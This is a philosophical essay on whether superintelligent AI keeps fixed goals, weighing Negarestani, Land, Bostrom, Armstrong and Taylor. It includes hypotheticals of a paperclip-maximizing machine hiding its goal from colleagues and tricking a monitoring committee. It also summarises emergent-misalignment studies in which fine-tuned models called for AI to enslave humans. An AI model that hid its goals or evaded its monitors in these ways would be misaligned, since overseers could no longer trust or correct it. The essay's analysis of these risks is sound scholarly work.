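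Negarestani attacks this inference in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a polemic in the online magazine Triple Ampersand. He needs oxygen to write, he says, but it doesn't follow that what he really wants is oxygen. Land's argument works only if "want" changes its meaning from having a goal to depending on something to reach it, and then to what a person truly desires. Negarestani also takes up Land's reference to the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who observed that roundabout methods of production can yield more in the end. A villager who gives up a week's fishing to weave a net will catch more fish afterwards. But the purpose of the net is still to catch fish, however long it takes to weave.

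This reply succeeds. Suppose someone offered the paperclip machine more paperclips than it could ever make, on condition that it never became more intelligent. The machine would accept and Pythia would refuse, so they have different goals, even if they behave alike as long as intelligence is the best route to paperclips. Many goals also require only a limited amount of intelligence. *Of Machines and Monkeys* gives the example of someone who must learn to read in order to read *Hamlet*, but who doesn't need to keep becoming a better reader forever.

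Le defends Land with an argument that doesn't depend on what any individual wants. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Le describes how competition compels producers to put most of their profits into better means of production, so that improving the means becomes the purpose of the whole process, whatever the producers intended. Le thinks Bostrom and Omohundro almost reach this conclusion when they say that agents with very different goals will pursue the same subgoals.

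Land agrees with most of this, but he warns that anyone confident that the process must win in the end is "in some sense deluded", because societies can contain it. He thinks the Chinese were extraordinarily good at preventing capitalism until a century of foreign humiliation broke their defences. He has not given up his view, since later in the conversation he compares the process to divine providence in Calvinist theology and calls providence the stronger side. But if containment can work even for a few centuries, the means become the end only where nobody stops the competition.

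### Le's case against Negarestani

In *Spirit in the Crypt*, Le collects ten objections to Land from *Intelligence and Spirit* and answers all of them on Land's behalf. Le's central charge is that Negarestani treats the human practice of giving and asking for reasons, which is one local form of intelligence, as the only possible form.

Le's main example is bitcoin. Anyone can copy a digital file, so a digital currency needs a way to stop people from spending the same coin twice. Banks do this by keeping the accounts. Bitcoin uses the blockchain, a public record that many computers share and extend by solving mathematical puzzles. The record excludes any payment that would spend a coin again. Land sees this as a way to separate real from counterfeit without a referee. Le concludes that some intelligent systems do without reasons and avoid the errors and biases of people who argue.

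The example is too narrow to support that conclusion. The blockchain can settle whether a coin has moved from one account to another, but not whether a fraudster tricked the owner into sending it. It also can't settle what its own rules should be. In 2017, after years of argument, users who disagreed about the size of bitcoin's blocks split the currency in two.

Connectionism, the approach to AI in which complex behaviour emerges from many simple, linked units rather than from explicit rules, gives Le a better example. Connectionist systems can do far more than keep accounts. But Negarestani's claims concern what a thinker must be able to do, not which parts it must have. Human brains are also networks of simple units, and humans give reasons. A neural network that could defend its claims and withdraw them when it met a good objection would fit Negarestani's account.

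Le still has a point despite these examples. A system that doesn't answer to reasons might outmanoeuvre Negarestani even if he declines to call it intelligent. *A Darkness unto Itself*, a later piece in Triple Ampersand, makes a similar concession. It keeps the book's account as a criterion for rational agency but no longer treats the book's story of development as the likely path of AI. It holds that current systems can become more effective at acting without the rational integration that goes with sapience.

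In the Urbanomic chapter *Artificial Will*, Le groups Negarestani with Bostrom because neither derives an agent's ends from the nature of intelligence. Le argues against both using Nietzsche's idea of the will to power. On Le's account, anyone who wills anything must also will the means to it, such as greater cognitive ability, creativity and resources. Le infers that these means are wired into all intelligent systems as fundamental drives. In a 2024 thesis with the same main title, Le adds that Bostrom and Negarestani both model AI on human capacities, values and ends.

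The two men can fairly be grouped together on this point, although they disagree about almost everything that follows from it. Le's alternative restates the Pythia argument in Nietzsche's vocabulary, and the oxygen reply works equally well against it.

Le also complains, in *Spirit in the Crypt*, that Bostrom imagines a superintelligence "enslaved" to the goals its programmers chose. But a slave has wishes that a master overrides, and the paperclip machine has no wishes for its goal to override unless we already assume that it secretly wants intelligence.

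### Winning and being right

Le closes the 2019 article by declaring that the dispute is no longer a matter for discussion and that "Only time will tell." Much of Negarestani's 2025 polemic answers this sentence. If the outcome settles the dispute, then whatever wins is right. Negarestani objects that out-competing a rival means surviving a process of selection, and that survival is not a justification. An intelligence that eliminated every other would have proved that it could do so, but not that its beliefs were true or its goals worth pursuing. He adds that anyone who says time will decide is giving a reason while pretending that reasons are obsolete.

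He also denies that we can learn what a process favoured from the survivors alone. If someone pours a box of balls through a sieve and the small balls happen to be green, green balls will collect underneath, although the sieve sorted them by size. Likewise, if the most profitable companies turned out to be the most intelligent, they might still owe their profits to something else, such as a monopoly. Negarestani makes a similar complaint about Land's faith in prices, which reflect scarcity, coercion and unequal information as well as a product's quality.

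These points refute Land wherever he treats the outcome of a competition as proof of what is real or valuable, but they do not refute the forecast that machines devoted to their own intelligence will win. If such machines eliminated all the others, people who had expected a universe of paperclips would have been wrong, even though the winners could not justify themselves. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* makes only the forecast and does not promise that the winners will be kind to us, so Negarestani's distinction does not refute it.

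Another part of his polemic does bear on the forecast. He draws on Alexander Bogdanov, a Russian revolutionary whose general theory of organisation extended Darwin's idea of selection. In Negarestani's reading, selection always happens in an environment, which people can remake. For instance, two organisations that depend on each other may do better by coordinating than by fighting, so which agents win will depend partly on the arrangements under which they compete. Land's remarks about China also support this point, although he regards containment as the enemy and Negarestani wants institutions that keep power open to correction. It is much less clear that any institution could keep setting the terms of competition for machines far more capable than its designers, and Bogdanov's theory does not guarantee that one could.

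## Whether responsiveness to reasons rules out a fixed goal

Bostrom's thesis is about machines that plan well, whereas Negarestani's denial on p. 397 is about machines with at least the full range of human conceptual abilities. If a machine could plan superbly without all of those abilities, Bostrom and Negarestani could both be right, and the machine could still cause a catastrophe by pursuing a goal such as making paperclips.

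Negarestani would refuse to call a machine intelligent if it could not bind itself by norms. In his 2025 polemic in Triple Ampersand, he writes that calling such a system superintelligent is "coronation without jurisdiction". But refusing to call the machine intelligent doesn't make it any less capable, and Bostrom allows that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational about means in every domain. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against placing minds on a single scale and expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others. If they are right, a machine might plan better than every human and still lack something that every human has. Their argument also counts against Bostrom's graph, which has only one axis for intelligence, though he could give each ability its own axis.

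If the disagreement is about more than the meaning of a word, Negarestani has to show that no machine could do science, make long-range plans or persuade people without sapience.

### What science and persuasion require

Armstrong's descriptions of AI give Negarestani some support. Armstrong defines a human-level AI as one that can do any task at least as well as an average person, including composing ironic limericks and debating the role of religion in politics. His superhuman machine would do the best research and motivate employees better than anyone else. No machine could do all this without handling reasons in some way.

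Negarestani has a fair case in science. Kepler had reasons to stop explaining planetary motion in terms of circles, and in stopping he did more than adjust a probability. A defender of Bostrom can answer that a machine could try many sets of concepts and keep whichever gave the best predictions and the shortest explanations. It would have to notice when a concept was failing, but it would not have to regard itself as answerable to anyone for having used it. Planning doesn't obviously require the machine to see itself as answerable either. A chess program keeps track of what each move rules out, and a plan for the real world needs the same kind of tracking with many more concepts.

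Persuasion is harder to explain away. To talk a shipyard into giving up its steel, a machine must anticipate objections, keep its story consistent and know which claims support which. Negarestani argues in the polemic that even cheating makes sense only against a background of rules that distinguish persuasion from proof. This seems right, but the cheat doesn't have to respect those rules if the victims do. A forged invoice works because the shipyard checks invoices, and the forger has to know what it will accept. Negarestani could reply that human forgers learned the rules as children, by making honest claims that other people corrected. A machine might instead learn them from a vast record of other people's arguments. One can ask whether it would then understand the rules or only imitate people who do, but the shipyard would still lose its steel.

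Science and persuasion require skill with reasons. Negarestani's conclusion about goals also requires the agent to let reasons bear on its own goals. People usually learn both together, and the book treats both as parts of sapience. The question is whether a machine could have the first without the second.

### The arguing paperclip-maker

Suppose a machine runs a wire factory and wants to make as many paperclips as possible. An engineer points out that its forecast of steel prices ignores a coming strike, and the machine withdraws the forecast. A chemist shows that thinner wire would hold paper just as well, and the machine redesigns the clip. Then a visitor asks why anyone should want so many paperclips. The machine fairly summarizes the arguments against making them, admits that it has no reason that would convince the visitor, and keeps making paperclips. It accepted the earlier corrections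 because they led to more paperclips, and giving up its goal would lead to fewer.

Armstrong suggests that developers could make such a machine by starting with the mind of a charity worker who is obsessed with saving lives in poorer countries but has no wish to meet the people there, and replacing "saving lives" with maximising paperclips. He calls this speculative, and Brandom's account of concepts helps to explain why it might fail. The worker wants to save lives because people suffer and have plans that death would ruin. These reasons don't support making paperclips, so the altered mind would have a goal that did not fit its other beliefs, and it might well drop the goal. But a machine that had learned to pursue paperclips from the start would not have these leftover beliefs.

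A follower of Brandom can't fault the machine simply for running out of reasons. A woman who loves chess may have no answer when asked why chess matters, but she might give it up if a friend told her it was ruining her marriage. Nothing anyone could tell the machine would count, for it, against making paperclips, so its devotion is less like a commitment than like thirst. The Brandomian can also complain about how the machine treats truth. Negarestani argued in 2014 that commitments bring further obligations, and the paperclip-maker does seem to acquire some, such as weighing evidence fairly. But it meets each obligation only while doing so helps it make paperclips. It would have no objection to a false belief about steel if that belief would produce more paperclips than a true one.

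These are real defects by Brandom's standards, but it is hard to see how they would hinder the machine's daily work. False beliefs about steel usually mean fewer paperclips, so it will check its evidence as carefully as an honest metallurgist would. The main disadvantage is social. Negarestani stresses that the best human thinking depends on people who check one another's errors, and few researchers would want a colleague who might betray them to make more paperclips. But they would have to know this about the machine, and it could hide its goal. It could also do its research with copies of itself or, as Bostrom allows, adopt promise-keeping as a final goal so that others could trust it.

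The machine has more trouble deciding what counts as a paperclip. It settles other disputes by asking which answer leads to more paperclips, but here that method would always favour the loosest definition. If any bent object counted, every twig would be a paperclip and the machine could stop making them. It needs some other standard, such as what its builders meant or what fits best with the rest of its knowledge. Once it argues about that, it is giving reasons about its own final goal. This is the strongest support for Negarestani's argument, but it is limited. The machine could keep classifying objects as it always has, and even if it argued its way to a new definition, it would probably still make things out of bent wire.

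### Revising a goal and improving it

Negarestani's five-step argument concludes that every goal is open to criticism. Even if that is true, a capable machine might still keep its goal. Predicting that it will change the goal requires a further premise about which criticisms it will meet and find convincing. Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, and suggests that this may be because they don't know precisely what those goals are. If so, a machine with an exactly specified goal would have less reason to let it drift.

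If the goal did change, it might not improve. Negarestani admits in the polemic that "A revising creature can manufacture better errors as easily as better truths." He relies on procedures and institutions that expose claims to counterargument and replication. A paperclip-maker that had to answer to people for years might learn something from them, but one that argued only with its own copies might reason its way to a goal that is no better, such as making staples. Moynihan's point that wherever there is a good there is also a better doesn't settle how a machine's goal will change, because two agents can each believe they are improving while their goals grow further apart.

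Armstrong borrows an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. Negarestani could fairly reply that a chess computer has no concept of what it is doing, but a machine with that concept could still prefer chess to feeding the hungry.

### Induction and Armstrong's argument

The attack on induction in the book's appendix does less damage to Armstrong's case than one might expect, given that the case begins with AIXI, which learns by induction. Armstrong uses AIXI because the same machinery works for whatever reward someone plugs in, not to justify induction. If Goodman and Putnam found a flaw in that machinery, the flaw is there whether the reward is for paperclips or for curing cancer, so it gives no reason to think that being intelligent limits which goals an agent can have.

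The attack weakens the claim that AIXI is the best possible agent. If general intelligence takes more than prediction and reward, we can't assume that an AIXI-like agent would design the most effective machine our universe allows. Armstrong mentions substitutes, including versions of AIXI that a computer could in principle run, but Putnam's method of constructing a sequence that defeats a given predictor applies to those too. Armstrong also imagines a supercomputer outside the universe, with unlimited computing power and a decent understanding of physics, that advises an obedient agent inside it. The supercomputer would start with much of the information that induction would otherwise have to provide, but it would still need to recognise which arrangements of atoms were paperclips. Armstrong says in a footnote that measuring a goal raises the symbol grounding problem, or how symbols come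 to stand for things. He sets that problem aside, but much of *Intelligence and Spirit* is about it.

Bayesians can also reply to Goodman that a machine can learn at several levels at once, using its experience with many kinds of object to learn which sorts of property tend to stay the same. According to a review of the book in TripleAmpersand Journal (2019), Negarestani's account of inference is incompatible with this approach, and both have gaps.

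Armstrong's other arguments don't need AIXI. The one that should worry Negarestani most combines the gunman and the person he threatens in a single machine. The threatened part can be as sapient as anyone and need not care about paperclips. The gunman part is too simple to have concepts, so its goal can stay fixed. Together they make paperclips skilfully for as long as the threat lasts, although no sapient agent has a fixed goal.

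Negarestani could reply that an intelligent system will find a way to disable a less intelligent guard on its goal. For superintelligent machines, Armstrong proposes a large committee of human-level AIs, devoted to goal *G*, that checks everything the superintelligence does. He concedes that the scheme would fail against a machine so far beyond us that it could trick or seduce any committee. On Negarestani's account it might fail sooner, since the committee members would also be sapient and might lose their devotion to *G*. A similar objection applies to the oracle argument. If answering any question about the world takes sapience, an oracle would have ends of its own and might decline to help make paperclips.

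### What can exist and what is likely to form

Armstrong asks which agents can exist, whereas Negarestani describes how minds form. They also mean different things by a goal, so they contradict each other less than Negarestani's flat denial on p. 397 suggests. Armstrong says that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, we can assume that ice cream is among its goals. Negarestani means a commitment that the agent could defend or give up. For example, a nurse might be willing to listen to any argument against caring for patients but never have heard a good one. She has a stable goal in Armstrong's sense, but it is still open to revision, as Negarestani requires. A sapient machine could likewise make paperclips for a billion years without refuting Negarestani, provided that it would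 have stopped if given a good enough reason.

They do disagree about what to expect of a machine that improves itself. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* doubts only that such a machine would keep a thin goal from its training, and does not dispute Armstrong's existence claim. Armstrong's case against convergence is more vulnerable to this doubt, because it assumes that builders and machines can usually preserve a goal through many rounds of improvement.

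Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, defends a middle view called the obliqueness thesis, which holds that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading every agent to the same ones. Taylor rejects the strong version of orthogonality, on which combining intelligence with a strange goal is no harder than combining it with a familiar one, apart from any difficulty in computing the goal itself. Taylor also rejects the "diagonal" view, suggested by Land's writings, that all final goals converge as intelligence increases.

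Taylor doubts that minds divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay as they are. An invented example shows part of the difficulty. Anna thinks the chance of rain is one in three. Ben thinks it is one in two, but whatever happens on a rainy day matters only half as much to him. For Anna, rainy outcomes have a weight of 1/3 and dry ones 2/3. For Ben, rainy outcomes have a weight of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and dry ones 1/2. Both give dry outcomes twice the weight of rainy ones, so they will always make the same choices. Nobody could tell from their behaviour that they differ in both belief and value. The result is limited to behaviour, because Anna and Ben may still keep their beliefs and values apart in their heads, and a programmer could store a machine's goal in a separate file.

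Taylor makes a stronger argument, that an agent must translate its goal whenever its picture of the world changes. Paperclips are an obvious category for a mind of roughly human ability, but a very simple mind can't recognise them, and a complete physics could leave them out. The arguing paperclip-maker faces this problem whenever it has to decide what its goal covers. This gives Negarestani a reason to expect goals to be revised even without a community of reasoners, but no assurance that the revised goals will be good. How far values would shift is an open question, which Taylor finds hard even to state in numbers.

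### Negarestani's 2026 statement and the evidence from training

In October 2026, Negarestani took up the question of how AI is actually developed. His *A Darkness unto Itself* (2026), published in TripleAmpersand Journal, responds to a paper on fully automated software that Jay (2026) had announced the month before in *The Superdark Factory*. The paper imagines a software factory whose architect sets its starting conditions and gives up control over what happens inside.

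In it he keeps the book's account as a criterion of rational agency but no longer treats its story of development as a forecast for AI. Negarestani had already expressed some unease about Kanzi's education in a chapter of the book that Urbanomic excerpted, where he remarks that the automaton's progress "looked suspiciously straightforward" and that the thought experiment had involved a sleight of hand.

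Giving up the forecast concedes a lot to Bostrom, whose thesis requires only that an agent be capable. If machines can keep getting more effective without becoming sapient, we can infer little about their goals from an argument about sapient agents. The essay also makes the criterion more precise. Negarestani denies that a rational agent needs complete knowledge of itself, since an organisation with partial models of its own workings can still revise parts of them. But the agent does need some capacity to revise the terms under which it acts. The arguing paperclip-maker can revise everything except the goal by which it judges all its other changes, so it would fail Negarestani's test but continue making paperclips.

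Experiments on language models show that training can change what a fluent system appears to value. Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, and some of its answers called for AI to enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers. In a further experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the effect almost disappeared.

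In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained smaller models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Up to 40 per cent of the models' answers to general questions were misaligned, yet 99 per cent were coherent. In an earlier model trained on insecure code, only 67 per cent were coherent. The results show that a model can keep making sense while its apparent values get worse. But coherence is a weak test of ability, so they don't show whether the model can still prove a theorem or plan a project.

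These results give Bostrom some support. The models' values changed because they were trained on a few thousand examples, not because anyone gave them a reason to change. The security-class experiment also gives Negarestani some support. The assistant wrote the same insecure code in both sets of examples, but harmful behavior spread beyond coding only when the examples showed it deceiving the user. The model had evidently learned some connection between this deception and other kinds of harm, which resembles the way Brandom thinks one commitment brings others with it.

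Neither study can establish whether a model is sapient. The researchers scored what the models wrote, and a system that responds to reasons could write the same things as one that has only learned what such responses usually look like. The studies also didn't test whether a model would preserve its own goal, since outsiders did the retraining. A closer test would give a capable model a final goal and some control over its own training, then expose it to good and bad objections to that goal. If the model changed its goal in response to good objections but not bad ones, however often the bad ones were repeated, that would be evidence for Negarestani. If it kept its goal regardless, he could say it was never sapient. But if he would say this about every such machine, his claim about fixed goals becomes true by definition, and Bostrom can accept it.
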